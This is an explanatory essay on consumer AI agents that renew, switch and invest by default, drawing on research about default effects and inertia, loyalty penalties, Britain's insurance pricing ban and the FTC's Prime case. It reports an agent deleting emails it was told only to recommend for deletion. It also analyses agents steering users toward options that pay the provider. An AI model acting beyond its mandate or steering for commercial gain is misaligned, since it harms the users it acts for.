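# Whose interests AI agents serve when they renew, switch and invest for consumers by default

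## What it means for an AI agent to act on a default

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Consumers can now hand an agent their bills, their shopping and part of their savings, and some agents keep acting for weeks without asking again. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, lists renewing policies among the "life admin" that agents could take over.

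Take a couple whose home insurance renews in three weeks at a higher price than last year. A streaming service that one of them tried for free in the spring charges their card every month, and neither has noticed. They keep $20,000 in a savings account that pays 0.4% a year. Top online accounts have paid more than 4%, according to the newsletter essay *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*. At 4%, the couple would earn about $720 more a year. They connect an agent to their email, card and bank, type "please look after all this", and go on holiday.

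A *delegate agent*, or agent, is an AI system that acts on a consumer's behalf, for example by renewing, switching or investing. The couple are its *user*, the consumer it acts for (lawyers call this the principal). The *provider* is the company that builds or runs the agent. *Sellers* are the firms whose products the agent may buy, renew, cancel or switch to, here the insurer, the streaming service, the bank and their competitors. The instruction the couple typed gives the agent a *mandate*, the authority to take certain actions, within certain limits and for a certain time. Their mandate is a poor one because it doesn't specify any of the three.

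A *default* is what happens if the person concerned does nothing. *Inertia* is people's tendency to stay with a current contract, supplier or setting even when changing would leave them better off. The term describes the behaviour, whatever the reason for it. A customer who stays with an insurer may be lazy, busy or fond of the company.

An agent acts on a default when it decides something for the user that the user has neither requested nor refused. Leaving things alone has to count as such a decision. Ambrish Tyagi, who founded the savings start-up Rivo, told the trade newsletter This Week in Fintech about several hundred thousand dollars left with an adviser at a large bank. The money had earned roughly 0.4% over a decade, and when Tyagi complained, the adviser answered, "You didn't tell me what to do." Tyagi sells a remedy for this problem, so the story also promotes the business. Still,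 few people would accept that answer from an adviser, and it would be no better from an AI agent.

### Three defaults in one household

People use the word "default" for the seller's terms, the agent's behaviour and the choice of the agent itself. Arguments about consumer agents go wrong when they shift from one meaning to another.

The seller's default is written into the contract. The insurer's and the streaming service's terms each let the company charge customers again if they say nothing. A pre-ticked box on a checkout page works the same way. *Agentic AI in retail*, by the accountancy firm KPMG, describes a default setting as a predefined choice that the user must take active steps to change. The couple never took those steps, and they hired the agent partly to take them.

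An agent's default is what it does when its user is silent. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) observe in *Designing Loyalty* that some agents pause for approval before each action while others run a whole sequence unsupervised, and that where an agent falls between the two is a design choice. Even an agent that always asks has a default. If it texts a user to ask whether it should cancel a streaming service, gets no reply and waits, the service takes another month's payment. Its default is to let the seller's terms stand, which protects the user against rash cancellations but costs them money on everything they forget.

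Some agents come preinstalled. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have put their own agents into browsers and apps, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Certain smartphones in China come with Doubao, a voice assistant that can complete tasks across any app on the phone if the user permits it. Few people will compare agents before using one. Most will use whichever is already on their phone. The DRCF thinks the risk that users then stay locked in to one provider could be significant.

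All three defaults can apply at once. If the preinstalled agent treats silence as consent to renew, and the insurer's contract renews automatically, the couple will pay the higher premium without having chosen the insurer's terms, the agent's rule or the agent. A remedy for one default may not affect the others. A ban on pre-ticked boxes, for example, would not change how the agent treats silence.

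### Disloyalty, mistakes and misunderstandings

Suppose the couple come home and find that the agent let the insurance renew at the higher price. They would want to know why, but they couldn't find the reason on the bill.

Perhaps the agent mistook a rival's two-year price for a one-year price and concluded that the rival was more expensive. That would be a factual mistake made while pursuing the right aim. Perhaps the agent took "look after all this" as an instruction to keep everything in force, when the couple meant that it should find them better deals. In that case it misunderstood the instruction and competently pursued an aim they did not have. Or perhaps the insurer pays the provider for every renewal, and the provider built the agent to favour renewals for that reason. Only this last act is disloyal. It is an example of *steering*, which means moving a choice towards an option that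 pays the provider or a seller when something else would serve the user better.

A disloyal agent differs from a mistaken one in the cause of its choice. An agent swayed by an insurer's payment would choose differently if it were rebuilt without that payment, but removing the payment would not correct a misread quote. The provider's commercial interest can enter through a ranking rule or through training, so steering does not require malice in the software.

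Most of the well-known accidents with agents so far have involved error rather than disloyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent broke its mandate by deleting them, but nobody earned anything from the lost emails, so the case concerns reliability much more than loyalty. Robinhood, an American brokerage, likewise warns customers in *Trading with your agent* that agents can "make errors, misinterpret instructions" and act on outdated information. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, is worried about agents that act without approval or go beyond what the user intended.

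An agent that works as its provider designed it to, but against the user's interests, poses a different danger from one that makes errors. The DRCF also treats this danger separately, noting that undisclosed partnerships may shape what an agent does. The law firm Bristows likewise distinguishes error from commercial incentive in *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, its note on research by the British competition authority.

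Some cases are hard to classify as either mistakes or disloyalty. A provider may discover that a bug in its agent brings in commission, and be slow to fix the bug. This starts as a mistake but arguably becomes disloyalty once the provider knows about it and leaves it alone.

Consumers can also lose out when an agent is loyal and makes no error. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a shopping platform on which an AI assistant honestly shortlists the two best products for each consumer. Some consumers who would previously have chosen the premium product over a cheap one now see it beside a mid-range one. The extra price then stands out more than the extra quality, so they buy the mid-range product and lose more in quality than they save. The result depends on the model's assumptions about attention, but it suggests that a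 bad outcome alone is not evidence of disloyalty.

### What consumer agents can do at the end of 2026

Guo and colleagues distinguish *assistance*, in which the AI recommends and the consumer picks, from *delegation*, in which the AI picks and the consumer at most approves. The distinction matters for the products below because a user who approves every purchase may still have seen only one option each time.

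In April 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which can also fill a cart and make routine purchases. Meta introduced Muse that September, a general agent that people message like a friend. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and lower a bill, and it checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything.

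Muse also allows a much narrower mandate than the couple's. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before.

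The budgeting app Rocket Money launched Rowan, an AI agent that handles subscriptions, in August 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). Rowan works by text message. If it notices that a customer pays for HBO twice, or that an internet bill has gone up by $15, Rocket Money says it offers to cancel or to negotiate. The company's slogan, in *Put your money at ease, with Rowan*, is "Your approval, every time," but a single approval can cover a series of transfers. Once a customer tells Rowan to round up each coffee purchase and put the difference into savings, the process runs automatically, according to The Paypers' *Rocket Money launches Rowan AI agent for personal finance*.

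Agents that switch consumers to a new supplier are less developed. *Custobots and consumer law*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes agents that guide or even carry out a switch, but Meta and Rocket Money mostly advertise lower bills. An agent that negotiates with the couple's current insurer would help them somewhat, but they would stay with that insurer.

Agents ask for approval less often when they manage savings. Rivo watches a customer's current account, moves idle cash into short-term US Treasury bills and moves it back in time to pay the customer's bills. The London company Cleo launched a similar service in February, which it promises will handle "previously approved decisions automatically" within limits that the user sets (Cleo, 2026). However, four of the largest US banks let outside agents look at accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't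 Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). At one of these banks, an outside agent could find a better rate but have to leave the transfer to the customer.

Investing has moved fastest. In late September, Robinhood began opening trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, puts money in a dedicated account and types instructions in plain English. Roberts describes confirmation before each trade as something users can opt for, but Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists approvals as on by default. A customer who never opens the settings would therefore have to approve each trade according to the product page, but not according to Roberts. The two accounts may describe different times, since Robinhood's *Friday Agent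 Agreement*, written for the test period, warned that the approval setting was unfinished. Under that agreement, a customer who switches approvals off is responsible for every trade the agent then places. Robinhood also plans "Loops", which would let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule, but its product page still listed them as coming soon at the end of October.

Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit and chooses at the start whether to approve each purchase (Robinhood, 2026).

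| Agent | What it does | What happens if the user says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Shops, fills in forms, negotiates | Purchases wait; lower-risk tasks authorised earlier go ahead |
| Rowan (Rocket Money) | Cancels subscriptions, negotiates bills | The subscription continues; savings rules already set keep running |
| Autopilot (Cleo) | Makes everyday money moves | Decisions approved earlier go ahead |
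| Autopilot (Rivo) | Moves idle cash into Treasury bills and back | The cash moves |
| Robinhood Agents | Trade investments | No trade with approvals on; the trade goes through with approvals off |
| Agentic Credit Card (Robinhood) | Pays for purchases | Depends on the choice made at the start |

Few people use these products for large sums yet. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, and The Information found that they were mostly experimenting. Robinhood later put the totals at about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, according to Finder. The number of accounts has grown rapidly but is still less than 1% of Robinhood's customer count.

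### The puzzle

Agents may well help the people who never switch. Customers of three American banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo) keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). The money stays there largely because customers rarely shop around. An agent can compare rates every night at almost no cost, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* puts the possible loss to banks at tens of billions of dollars. Much of that money would go to households like the couple's, which would only have had to connect an account.

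People who do not check their bank statements are unlikely to check what their agent does. A couple who missed a monthly streaming charge will probably also miss that their agent keeps renewing their policy with an insurer that pays the agent's provider. Muse carries no advertising, though Meta told Axios that it is exploring income from commerce.

Even an honest provider can come to depend on inertia. Rivo discloses a monthly fee of 0.05% of the average balance, which is $10 on the couple's $20,000. The fee is small compared with the interest they now forgo, but Rivo collects it for as long as they leave the money where it is, and the fee doesn't reward Rivo for telling them about a better place to put it. So an agent could end the harm that inertia does to the couple, or it could let the provider profit from their inertia instead of the bank.

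## Why people stay with defaults, and what staying shows

Whether staying with a default is evidence that people are content with it depends on why they stay. The couple's bank could argue that they must be content with 0.4% because they were free to move their money. An agent's provider could make a similar argument about a customer who didn't complain when the agent renewed a policy twice. Economists have studied why people stay with defaults most closely in pensions and health insurance, where the sums are large and the records are good.

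### A pension plan that changed its default

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the rules of its 401(k), the standard US workplace pension account. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to save had to sign up, choose a contribution rate and pick their investments. From then on, the company automatically enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk fund that behaves much like a savings account. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time.

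Madrian and Shea compared employees hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before it. Because people tend to join a pension plan as they settle into a job, they looked at each group when its members had worked there for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% were saving in the plan, compared with 86% of the automatically enrolled group. The company had also shortened the wait before new staff could join, but a separate comparison suggested that this made almost no difference. Participation also became more equal across pay bands, ranging from 13% to 68% in the earlier group and from 80% to 95% in the later one.

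Most of the new savers also kept the rate and the fund that the company had picked. Of all employees hired after the change, 61% were saving exactly 3% of their pay and had all of it in the money market fund. Only 1% of earlier employees, who had to choose for themselves, had that combination. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents to every dollar saved, up to 6% of pay, so employees who stayed at 3% missed out on half of the money it offered.

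The default even lowered some people's savings. Madrian and Shea calculated that 53% of new employees would be saving 3% if the change had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing. The actual figure was 65%. The other 12% would probably have joined anyway and picked a different rate, usually a higher one. Average contributions among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay, but so many more people took part that the average across all employees rose from about 2.7% to about 3.8%. In the published version of the paper, quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea mention simulations in which total savings under automatic enrolment fall behind after a few years.

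### Why the effect on savings shrinks

Later evidence is less discouraging than those simulations, but still shows a much smaller benefit than the jump in participation would suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed about 118,000 employees whom nine firms hired just before or just after changing their defaults. The firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. Extrapolating from the first year, with optimistic assumptions about later behaviour, gives an average gain in savings of 2.6% of income. The gain fell to 0.6% when they accounted for what employees actually did later.

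Part of the difference arose because many employees whom the firms had not enrolled automatically joined later and raised their contributions faster than automatically enrolled employees did. At one firm, the gap between the two groups fell from 2.3% of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the twelfth month.

Employees also refused automatic increases more often than earlier research had implied. In a wider sample of 21 firms, contributions rose by one percentage point a year unless the employee objected. The first increase was accepted by 43% of employees, and the third by 29%. Acceptance is around 60% in plans run by the fund company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates instead of their own, the estimated gain at firms that had introduced both policies rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, still far below the early forecasts.

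Job changes caused much of the remaining damage. Between 43% and 90% of employees had left their firm within five years, many of them before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions. On average, leavers took out 42% of their balances in cash. Some people who had acquired a pension by default also lost it by default, because an employer could close an account of less than $1,000 without asking and send the owner a cheque.

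The 0.6% is a rough figure because it comes from nine firms and assumes that people who change jobs find a similar plan and behave as they did before. Still, it shows that some people do change their defaults, and Choi and colleagues conclude that savers are "less passive than commonly believed". Where firms had introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice. At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, the share of automatically enrolled savers who kept both the default rate and the default fund fell slowly, from 92% to 57% over 15 months.

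### Four reasons for staying

The most obvious reason people stay with a default is the effort of switching. Comparing offers and filling in forms takes time, and a customer who values that time at more than the possible saving is better off staying. Other customers stay out of inattention. They never weigh the effort against the saving, because they don't think about the contract or don't know that they can switch.

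A third reason is *present bias*, the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. Suppose a customer would save $120 over the coming year by changing internet supplier, but would pay $90 to avoid the effort of changing. Switching would leave the customer $30 better off. But a present-biased customer who counts future gains at 0.7 of their value treats the saving as worth only $84 (0.7 × 120). That is less than $90, so the customer stays.

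Switching next month looks better to the same customer. The effort is now in the future too, so it feels like $63, while the saving still feels like $84 (or $77 after losing a month of it). The customer therefore sincerely intends to switch next month. But when next month comes, the effort feels like $90 again, and the customer puts off switching once more.

Customers may keep putting off a switch even when the saving is larger. Once the saving passes about $129 a year (90 ÷ 0.7), switching today looks better than never switching. But customers who believe they will switch next month compare today with next month. Waiting makes the effort seem $27 smaller and loses them one month's saving, which they also count at 0.7 of its value. On these numbers, waiting looks better until the saving passes about $463 a year. If they can delay one day at a time, the threshold is about $14,000 a year. Madrian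 and Shea cite a model by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which people like this may never move their money out of a poor investment, even though moving it is fairly easy.

Finally, people may take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea found signs of this among employees hired before the company began enrolling new staff automatically. Those who joined the plan after that change were much more likely to use the money market fund, the default for newer colleagues, than those who had joined before it. They had to choose their own funds, so neither inattention nor delay explains their choice. They most likely took the default as the company's recommendation. But people who join late might also be more cautious investors, so the evidence is only suggestive.

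### A test with randomly assigned drug plans

If people stay with a default because switching takes effort, more of them should leave as the default gets worse, whereas its quality should matter much less if they aren't paying attention. This is difficult to test because people usually have different defaults for a reason that may also affect how they behave.

*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studies prescription drug plans in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Private insurers run these plans. People on low incomes can have certain plans free, and if they don't choose one, the programme picks one for them at random. For these members, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. Only 16% of newcomers rejected the random plan at the outset. After five years, 55% had never chosen a plan themselves.

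The programme also changes the default for some existing members. If a plan raises its price above the subsidy, the programme moves the members it originally placed there to another randomly chosen plan unless they object. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of members switched when their plan was priced just below the subsidy, compared with about 97% when it was priced just above, even though the latter could have kept their plan for a few dollars a month. Members who had seemed attached to a plan left it once leaving required no action. The new charge put some people off, but the researchers estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the difference.

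Random reassignment also gave some people much worse plans than others. Members assigned to the worst-fitting fifth of plans, which covered the fewest of the drugs they already took, cut their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for other reassigned members. Yet they were only about two percentage points more likely to make a choice of their own. Few members chose for themselves even among the tenth for whom the available plans differed most. For them, a worst-fitting plan cut drug consumption by nearly 30%, worth about $1,100 a year. Of those who got one, 7.6% made an active choice, compared with 3.4% of those who got a best-fitting plan.

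Effort alone could explain these figures only if more than nine in ten of these people would give up over $1,000 worth of drugs to avoid switching, even though they could return to their old plan without searching for a new one. People who choose actively once often don't do so the next time, as they should if switching were very easy for a few people and extremely hard for nearly everyone else. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied 32,852 members whose plans closed. Of those who had picked the closing plan themselves, only about 26% made an active choice the next time. The researchers estimate that two-thirds of the variation in attention comes from changes within the same person over time.

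This is strong evidence against a fixed cost of effort. It also counts against the simplest kind of present bias, under which the internet customer would switch once the saving passed $129. It is weaker evidence against repeated postponement, which can continue even when the stakes are much higher. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out temporary fatigue, and they suspect that some members did not know they could switch. Others may have read an official letter naming a plan as advice, at least until a pharmacist told them the plan did not cover their prescription.

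The members in this study were over 65 and poor, and many were ill, so the percentages may not apply to home insurance or savings accounts. Lower drug spending is also an imperfect measure of harm. If all drugs of the same type were perfect substitutes, the average loss from reassignment would be 2.1% instead of 6.4%.

### "They stayed, so they prefer it"

The bank's argument about the couple has several premises that usually go unstated:

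1. The customer knew about the alternatives and knew that switching was possible.
2. The effort of switching was too small to decide the matter.
3. The customer judged the options on their merits, without relying on whoever set the default.
4. The customer would still endorse the decision when thinking ahead.
5. Therefore, a customer who stayed prefers the default to the alternatives.

Inattention undermines the first premise. Someone who never thought about their savings account did not compare it with anything, so staying with it is not evidence of what they prefer.

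When switching takes effort, staying with a supplier doesn't show that a customer prefers it. A customer who passes up an $80 saving to avoid $90 worth of trouble has made a sensible choice, but they were choosing to avoid the trouble. They may not like the supplier, and would switch if somebody else did the work. An agent can do that work, so the years a customer stayed put before having one are a poor guide to what they would want it to do.

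If customers take the default as advice, the third premise fails and the argument becomes circular. Employees keep the money market fund because they assume the company thinks it suits them, and the company then treats their staying as evidence that the fund suits them.

Present bias is a harder case, because the customer considered switching and decided against it. The customer plans to switch every month and never decides to keep the old supplier for good, though each decision to put it off is arguably as much the customer's own as the plan. At the very least, staying doesn't show which of the two preferences an adviser should follow.

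The Medicare figures give a rough estimate of how strongly staying with a default plan indicates that it fits. In the group with the most at stake, 96.6% of members with a best-fitting plan make no active choice, as do 92.4% of those with a worst-fitting plan. If a member of this group is equally likely to have been given either kind of plan, learning that they did nothing raises the probability that the plan fits well from 50% to just 51%. Learning that they made an active choice is more informative, because it raises the probability that the plan fits badly from 50% to 69%.

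Assuming that passive customers dislike what they have would also be wrong. Staying can support a conclusion about preferences when there is other evidence for it. Madrian and Shea argued that most automatically enrolled employees did want to save, partly because so few of them dropped out after the first month. That alone would repeat the bank's argument, but they also noted that employees who had to sign up for themselves kept joining over the years, which required a decision. There is no similar evidence that employees preferred the money market fund, since few people put all their savings there when they had to choose.

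### Which default is best, and when to force a choice

Whoever sets a default must choose it without knowing what each person prefers. Improving the default has two effects, which Brot-Goldberg and colleagues set out in a formula. Suppose 90 out of 100 customers stay with a default, and it becomes $10 better for each of them. Together they gain $900. But if the improvement also leads two others to stop choosing for themselves, and each would have been $50 better off by choosing, even after counting the effort, the total gain falls to $800.

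If people don't respond to the quality of the default, the second effect disappears and the best default is the one that serves passive people best. If they do respond, a bad default can be useful because it pushes them into choosing. The push helps people who were passive by mistake, but it also forces effort on people who had good reason to avoid it. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues cite work by Douglas Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov on this point. The best policy can range from a deliberately terrible default to one that fits people as well as possible, depending on whether one treats passivity as a mistake or as a response to real costs. The Medicare results make the terrible default look dangerous, since most members who got a bad plan stayed in it.

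Another option is to set no default and require people to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied new employees who had to state whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. Within three months, savings reached a pattern that would have taken thirty months to emerge under ordinary sign-up. This suggests that much of the requirement's effect came from removing delay.

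In a theoretical model, Carroll and colleagues find that forcing people to choose works best when they are strongly inclined to procrastinate and want very different things. A single default would then suit few of them, and the rest would be slow to change it. Carroll and colleagues noted in the 2005 version of the paper that the case for this is even stronger if people wrongly expect to act soon. Poor financial knowledge is a reason against forcing a choice, because people who don't understand the options may choose badly.

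The streaming service is a good thing for an agent to ask the couple about, because some households want it and others don't, and the couple need no expertise to answer. The case for a well-chosen default is stronger with their spare cash, because where to keep it is harder for them to judge and most people earning 0.4% would like a higher rate at the same risk. An agent also can't ask its user about every decision. The reflexive approvals that Meta's executives described are little better than silence as evidence of what someone wants.

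## How firms earn money from customers who do not switch

A company can profit from inertia without knowing what causes it if it can predict how many customers will stay. Insurers and subscription services can predict this from years of records and set their prices accordingly.

### A cheap first year and an expensive renewal

Suppose the couple's home insurance costs the insurer $330 a year to supply, including expected claims. The insurer charges new customers $300 and renewing customers $400. It loses $30 on each new customer in the first year. If 70% of them renew, it earns $70 on each renewal, or $49 per original customer (0.7 × 70). Over the two years, it makes $19 per original customer. The *loyalty penalty*, the extra amount that long-standing customers pay compared with new ones, is $100.

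Because the first price is low, the insurer would lose money over the two years if fewer than 43% of customers renewed. An insurer that can tell which customers are likely to leave earns more by offering them a modest renewal price and charging the others a higher one.

Rivals who see the $19 profit will cut their own first-year prices to win customers. If they compete until nobody makes a profit, the first-year price falls to $281. The insurer then loses $49 per customer in the first year and earns it back in the second from those who renew. Out of every 100 customers, the 30 who leave after a year each pay $49 less than their insurance cost. The 70 who renew each pay $681 for two years of insurance that cost $660, or $21 too much. The total underpayment and the total overpayment are both $1,470, so the customers who stay pay for the discount of those who leave. Competition removes the insurer's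 profit but raises the loyalty penalty from $100 to $119.

Insurers can also charge existing customers more than new ones even where everyone in a plan pays the same premium, as in the Medicare drug plans that Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied. An insurer can raise the premium on an old plan, whose members rarely leave, and open a cheaper plan to attract newcomers, as Ericson (2014) explains in *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing in the Medicare Part D Prescription Drug Insurance Exchange*. Ericson found that old plans cost about 10% more than comparable new ones.

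### What forgotten subscriptions are worth

Streaming services usually charge old and new subscribers the same price. They profit from inertia when people keep paying for a subscription they would cancel if they thought about it. That profit is hard to measure because satisfied and forgetful subscribers look the same in the company's accounts.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, distinguished subscribers who choose to stay from those who aren't paying attention by looking at what happens when people get a new payment card because the old one has expired or gone missing. The new card has a different expiry date and security code, so subscribers usually have to enter its details to keep the service. This briefly reverses the usual default, so a subscriber who does nothing loses the subscription. If all subscribers were paying attention and wanted to stay, few would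 leave just because their card had changed.

Einav and colleagues used records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions over two years. The subscriptions were to ten popular services, including entertainment, home security, newspapers and retail goods. The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in ordinary months, compared with 8% a month around a card replacement, and all ten showed a drop. People might have moved their subscriptions to another card while they waited for the new one, but their grocery purchases on the account recovered completely, which suggests that they had not changed cards for good. The Danish competition authority similarly found that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel after a rejected payment.

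To estimate what subscribers' inattention is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues built a model in which the value of a service to each subscriber rises and falls over time. Attentive subscribers cancel once that value falls below the price, while the others keep paying. The model fits the card data best if only 18% of subscribers are attentive in a typical month. Estimates for individual services ranged from under 5% to about 50%.

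Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of payments, first with these levels of attention and then with everyone attentive. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average. With that increase, a service would get $87 of every $187 from people who would already have cancelled if they had been paying attention. The increase ranged from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where inattention lengthened the average subscription from 3.9 months to 14.2.

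A second model, in which subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the data almost as well. In this model, revenue rises by 120% on average. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, but they can't confirm this with their data. In both models, inertia roughly doubles what these services earn from a given group of subscribers.

The true gain to sellers is probably smaller than in the simulations, which assume that people who cancel never come back. About 20% of those who stopped paying for two months or more returned during the study. The simulations also treat the price and who signs up as fixed. In a newspaper experiment by Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain, which Einav and colleagues cite, fewer people subscribed when the subscription renewed automatically. Some people evidently foresee their own inertia and don't sign up.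 In *Discussion*, a commentary on the card study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but adds that it is "unclear just how bad" this is without knowing why those people don't cancel.

The losses may fall more heavily on people who are less comfortable managing money. Subscribers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive than others, and sellers gained more from their inertia. But they made up only 1.4% of the sample, and the researchers found no meaningful differences between richer and poorer neighbourhoods, or by other local characteristics. They also note that several companies now sell subscriptions to services that find and cancel unwanted subscriptions.

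### Britain's ban on loyalty penalties in insurance

Britain has tried to stop firms in two large markets from offering a cheap first year followed by an expensive renewal. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), estimated that about six million home and motor insurance customers were losing out because they did not shop around. They could have saved around £1.2 billion a year, which works out at about £200 each, by paying the average price for their level of risk, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*.

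Insurers charged these customers more through *price walking*, which means raising the price a little at each renewal. Most firms used complex pricing techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, according to *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). Many customers didn't know about this, and those who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. Some insurers also made customers phone to stop automatic renewal.

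Since January 2022, an insurer has not been allowed to charge a renewing home or motor customer more than it would charge the same person as a new customer. It must also let people stop automatic renewal the same way they bought the policy. Chan and colleagues at the FCA compared average prices before and after the change.

| Average price | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
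| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the extra amount that existing customers paid compared with new ones fell from £95 to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers still benefited, since their price stayed level while the claims that insurers expected on an average home policy rose by 49%. In motor insurance, new customers already paid more than existing ones, and the gap widened from £21 to £109. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because long-standing motor customers are much less risky to insure and so should already have been paying far less than new ones.

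The remaining £49 gap in home insurance could exist even if insurers are following the rule. People who choose a policy for reasons other than price are less likely to shop around later, so long-standing customers tend to hold more expensive policies. When FCA supervisors investigated suspicious patterns, they mostly found technical errors or legitimate explanations. Still, the rule equalises what old and new customers pay only for the same product, a limit that Ericson's Medicare evidence also illustrates.

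Prices in both markets also rose with inflation, so Chan and colleagues used a statistical model to isolate the effect of the ban. They estimate that it lowered motor prices by £6.63 per policy, which would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3 billion. They found no statistically significant effect for home insurance. Before the ban, the FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and £1.7 billion in home insurance.

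Some of the saving may have come from reduced cover. Chan and colleagues found no reduction in the number of features in standard policies, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. The consumer group Fairer Finance criticised the FCA for playing down the spread of stripped-down policies. It pointed to research in the evaluation that found the number of "essentials" policies had tripled.

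The ban has not made customers noticeably more active. The share of home policies that were set to renew automatically when they began rose from 54% to 70%. The reform helps customers who do nothing mainly by making it cheaper to stay with their insurer.

### Who pays for the low first price

Insurers can reply that they do not keep all the money they make on renewals, because competition forces them to spend it on discounts for new customers. In the example above, the whole $49 went to these discounts.

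The British ban is a rough test of this reply. If competition had been returning all renewal profit to customers, a ban would change who pays but leave the average price about the same. The home insurance results are consistent with that, since the gap halved with no detectable effect on overall prices. Motor prices fell, but only by about 1.5% of the average premium before the ban. Insurers had either kept a little of the renewal profit or spent it on attracting customers. These estimates are too imprecise to show what share customers got back, but nothing in them suggests that insurers were keeping most of it.

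However, the customers who fund the discounts often don't receive them. Suppose a ban makes the insurer in the example charge everyone $330. Someone who switched every year and paid $281 each time would now pay $49 more. The couple, who let their policy renew at $400, would save $70 on every renewal. A customer who joins at the discount and renews once would pay $660 over two years instead of $681. The FCA expected that regular switchers might lose out, and new customers did pay about £46 more for home insurance after its reform.

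Many British customers did not know that their insurer raised prices on people who stayed, so they had not knowingly chosen to pay for convenience. This weakens the argument that people who switch every year earn their discount by making the effort. Some of that effort is also wasted. Customers spend hours avoiding a price rise that exists only because others don't avoid it, and insurers spend heavily to win customers from one another. The FCA forecast that its ban would save firms more than £500 million by reducing this kind of switching.

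A discount that depends on other people's inertia would also shrink if agents began switching for everyone.

### Making it hard to leave

Companies can also earn money from customers who decide to leave, by making it difficult to cancel. In the largest case so far, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its subscription that includes free delivery. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and deliberately making it hard for them to leave. People who did not want to join saw a button that read, "No, I don't want Free Shipping." Customers who wanted to cancel had to get through several screens, turn down special offers and confirm their decision more than once, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*.

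The FTC also quoted internal Amazon documents. One called subscription selling "a bit of a shady world", and another described leading customers into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". These remarks suggest that some people at Amazon knew about the problem, but the FTC picked them for its own announcement, so they don't show how widely staff held such views.

The court rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, and the trial began on 22 September 2025. The two sides settled on the fourth day (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers had been affected, which means an average of about $43 per customer in refunds. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune's Smith (2025) that the company and its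 executives had "always followed the law".

Under the settlement, Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime and tell them before they join what it costs and whether it renews. It must also let them cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty or delay. These terms help people who have decided to leave much more than subscribers who have forgotten about Prime.

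### Subscription law at the end of 2026

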